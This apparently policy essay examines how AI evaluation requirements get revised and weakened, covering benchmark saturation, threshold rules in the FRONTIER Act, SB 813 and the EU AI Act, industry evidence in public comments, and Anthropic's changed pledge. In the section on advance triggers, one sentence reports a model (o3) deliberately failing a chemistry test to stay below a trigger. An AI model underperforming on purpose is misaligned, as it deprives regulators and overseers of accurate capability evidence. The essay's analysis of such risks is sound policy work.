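A requirement to assess AI models goes out of date as the models improve, so regulators need a way to change it without waiting for a new law. But each revision gives the assessed companies another chance to weaken the requirement, and those companies usually hold the evidence that regulators need. Current laws and bills include several ways for officials to revise the rules, and a determined company could exploit any of them.

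### A test that stopped working in 14 months

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026.

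Suppose a law passed in July 2025 had required an extra outside evaluation for any model that solved at least half of Tier 4. At first it would have applied to nobody. By late 2026 Astra would have been far above the threshold, and even a much more capable successor could have scored at most 2.4 points higher. Regulators would also have had to decide whether "half" meant 25 of the original problems or 22 of the corrected ones.

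No law relies on this test, but any rule that named a fixed test could fail in the same way. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and the think tank Interface, argues that evaluation standards may do harm if nobody can adapt them. They need adapting because models gain new abilities, sometimes abruptly, and test questions leak into training data.

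### Who supplies the evidence

To replace an outdated test, a regulator has to know what current models can do, how people misuse them and which safeguards work. Developers have most of the relevant records, but obtaining them would not be enough. Turning the records into useful evidence takes money and expertise that AI companies increasingly control, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). That article is about disputes over AI, but regulators face the same difficulty.

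A company can mislead a regulator without lying. Suppose it runs 40 studies of its monitoring software, and 30 find that the software works while 10 find serious gaps. If it submits only the 30 favorable studies, everything it submits is true, but the regulator may conclude that the software is reliable and drop a requirement to test it.

### Tools for revising a rule

A legislature can fix the goal in law and leave the methods to officials or evaluators. The FRONTIER Act sets the goal that the benefits of the largest developers' models should outweigh their catastrophic risk, and lets each IVO propose its own tests. According to the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO would also have to explain how it will keep those tests up to date, and it would lose its licence if new technology made them obsolete. But a developer could use that clause against a strict evaluator by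 claiming that the evaluator's methods were obsolete. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences and leaves the procedures for forming them to later regulations.

Officials can update guidance much faster than regulations, for which American agencies generally have to publish a draft and consider public comments. Dickinson warns that agencies already turn to guidance and informal enforcement because formal rulemaking is so slow, and that this makes them less transparent and accountable. A company that lost an argument in the legislature could win it later in a private meeting about how to word the guidance.

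Officials can also change a threshold by regulation. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission use a delegated act to raise or lower the Act's compute threshold and to add other indicators of what a model can do. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. This conflicts with its instruction to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which allow developers to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years and fall outside the bill. That would be a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could not do so. At each two-year review,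 the Under Secretary would publish a decision on whether to raise the thresholds, with reasons, but would not have to say whether they were already too high. One argument for this limit is that it stops an agency from extending its power to small developers without asking Congress. It also means that companies can lobby only for higher thresholds.

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly review of the minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. California's SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to review its criteria for IVOs "regularly", so even a review every ten years might comply. In the enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, the reasons for a revision include changes in state law, new technology, emerging best practices and "widely recognized industry standards". If the leading companies agreed to test models half as often, the agency could cite their agreement as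 a reason to relax its criteria. The list does not mention accidents or evaluators' findings.

Paskov and colleagues suggest updating evaluation standards every 12 months, or sooner if a qualified person raises an alarm. Frequent reviews would add another fixed cost that is hardest for small developers to cover, while large companies could afford staff to prepare for every review.

Expiry dates force officials to justify a measure again. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order suspending a dangerous model would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding based on the facts at that time. This protects a developer from an order that has outlived its purpose. However, an expiry date on a duty meant to be permanent helps its opponents, who only have to block renewal. A regulator could avoid this by letting the list of approved tests expire while keeping the duty to be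 tested.

Regulators can state in advance which test results will tighten or loosen a requirement, before anyone knows which companies will be affected. A regulator might announce that if two evaluators find that a model can break into more than 20 of 100 practice networks, its developer must have it tested every month. If none of that developer's models exceeds 20 for two years, testing drops to once a year. People who disagree about whether such models will appear soon can still agree on this rule. But a company could press for a trigger so high that no model would reach it, or for a test that its models do badly on. A model might also fail a test on purpose to stay below the trigger, as o3 did on the chemistry test.

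### How much evidence should a rule need?

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy" during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Many of the people making these calls had opposed the bill and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. They implied that lawmakers should not address such risks until there was more evidence of them.

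Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and 19 other academics and policy experts argue that AI policy should be based on evidence. They want governments to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also want governments to favour measures backed by good evidence, such as securing computer systems, which would reduce hacking whether or not the hackers used AI. They warn against relying entirely on training compute or cost to decide who has duties, and want a set process for updating every such criterion.

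Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that systematic biases in what the AI community studies also bias the evidence. If lawmakers demand too much proof, they will neglect the risks that researchers have studied least. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, and the same could happen with AI. The paper cites *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, a post by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs AI companies and would benefit from lighter rules.

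The two groups agree on more than this exchange suggests. Bommasani's group also cites tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings, and says that governments should act while they wait for better evidence. Both groups want rules that produce evidence. Bommasani's group proposes testing before release, more public information about companies' safety practices, reporting of harms after release, and legal protection for independent researchers. Many developers' terms of service forbid researchers to break a model's safeguards, even to find out how easily a criminal could do it.

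The main disagreement is over what a government should do while the evidence is missing. Suppose a type of model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a rule costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The rule would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so waiting three years for a conclusive study would cost the public a net $90 million. If the true chance were 0.1 percent, the rule would prevent only $5 million of expected harm a year, and the same wait would save a net $45 million. Nobody can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened, so the decision depends on which side has to prove its case.

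*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts predictions from technical methods and lessons from history as evidence, along with observed harm. A regulator could then act on a well-founded forecast, but would still have to explain the forecast. The report also describes how the suppression of independent tobacco research limited consumers' choices, weakened state policy and led to expensive lawsuits. This is a reason to keep rules that produce evidence even when loosening others. If a regulator stops requiring companies to report incidents, it may never see the evidence that it should require those reports again.

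### Who gives regulators evidence?

When an American agency plans a regulation, it publishes a notice and anyone can comment. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence in these comments. They found 40 requests for comment, from ten federal agencies, that were strongly related to AI and led to a government response. These drew 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after they removed near-identical comments, those under two pages and some other material. The researchers used AI models to extract the sources that each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

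They then compared commenters, adjusting for the length of each comment. The table shows citation rates relative to businesses.

| Commenter | All sources cited | Research articles cited | Share of cited works that were the commenter's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 15.6% |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.6% |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 13.7% |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 15.6% |
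| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 40.3% |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | Not given |

Businesses relied mostly on websites and cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but the paper's figures show that universities do. Preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review, made up 64 percent of businesses' citations of their own work, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

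Of 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all citations to the commenter's own material. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. A regulator who watched only for company research would miss most of these commenters.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. The study is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it counts citations rather than information. A developer could tell an agency that monitoring its users costs $4 million a year without citing anything, and universities may have no way to check the figure. Citations to websites could also include a company's own technical reports. The researchers could not measure whether the comments changed any rule, since many of the requests for comment have not led to one.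 They cite earlier research that found businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules.

The results weaken the claim that industry relies on evidence more than other groups do. Tran and colleagues point out that companies call for evidence-based policy but cite less evidence than almost anyone else, and suggest that the call may be a delaying tactic. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, where nobody can count the sources they cite.

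### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring software, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus delayed these dates by 16 and 12 months respectively. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

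When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that the harmonised standards were late and that many member states had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. Without the standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to meet broad requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, which would have been hardest for small companies.

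Civil rights groups objected that people would wait longer for protection from systems that rank, score or identify them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. The companies got much of what they wanted, but that does not prove capture, since the standards really were late.

Delaying the law because standards are late still creates a bad incentive. Companies' employees sit on the committees that write the standards, so companies that dislike the law gain from slow committees. Nobody has shown that companies slowed this work on purpose, though one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected that this had happened at other standards bodies. The AI Act already allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail to deliver. If the Commission had promised to publish these as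 soon as a committee missed its deadline, companies would have gained nothing from a slow committee.

The delay also favours established products. The EU moved the date for listed uses to December 2027, which gave companies 16 more months to put software on the market under the exemption for systems already on sale.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it rewrote in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company also added regular risk reports, which give outsiders more information.

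A reasonable argument for the change is that the public may be no safer if a careful company stops while a less careful rival a month behind continues. Amodei's call in September for developers to slow down together follows the same reasoning. But the old promise mattered most when competition was close, which is when a company is most tempted to take risks. If every leading developer adopted the new condition and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models were. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

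Companies can change their voluntary promises, which matters for regulation because several laws and bills rely on frameworks that developers write themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its framework. If the developer deleted a promise in March, an audit the following January might still find full compliance. The bill would require the developer to publish a justification, but would allow up to 30 days after a material change to do so. The Under Secretary's minimum standards could prevent some deletions, but only of promises they covered. A stronger rule would require the developer to give notice before the change and the auditor to report what the developer had removed.

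### Conditions for a sound revision

Regulators should publish the evidence behind a revision, or show it to accredited reviewers if it contains dangerous details or trade secrets. A company that submits a study should also have to list the other studies it ran on the same question. The regulator in the earlier example would then know that ten of the 40 studies had found serious gaps. Every commenter, including universities and campaign groups, should say which of its sources it wrote or paid for.

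Loosening a rule should take as much proof as tightening it. The AI Act comes close to this for its list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add a use only if it shows that the use is at least as risky as those already listed, and can remove one only if it shows that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that overall protection will not fall. Neither the EU's postponement nor Anthropic's new policy would have met such a test, because neither rested on evidence that the danger had fallen. Casper and colleagues might object that equal proof is too strict for tightening, since a catastrophe, unlike an unnecessary test, can't be undone. A regulator could meet this objection by adopting temporary measures on less evidence. These would expire after 90 days, like the FRONTIER Act's final suspension orders, unless officials produced more evidence.

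The experts who advise on revisions should not take money from the companies concerned. Paskov and colleagues propose a standing group of independent researchers to update the EU's evaluation standards, check the evaluators and audit their results. They considered housing it in the AI Act's scientific panel, which excludes people who are not independent of AI companies, or in its advisory forum, which admits industry members. The panel is the safer choice, because companies could still give it information without voting on the result. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that the group might not match industry salaries, and that conflict-of-interest rules could slow it down. Governments would therefore have to pay its members well, or choose between experts with conflicts of interest and advisers with too little expertise.

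Finally, regulators should give reasons that answer the main objections. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may have had good grounds for rejecting those comments, but they need to explain those grounds as well as acknowledge the comments. SB 813 requires the California agency to report its working groups' findings to the Legislature, but not to explain why it changed a criterion. If the agency dropped a test that evaluators wanted to keep, it should have to say what the test was for, what evidence showed it no longer worked, and what would replace it.
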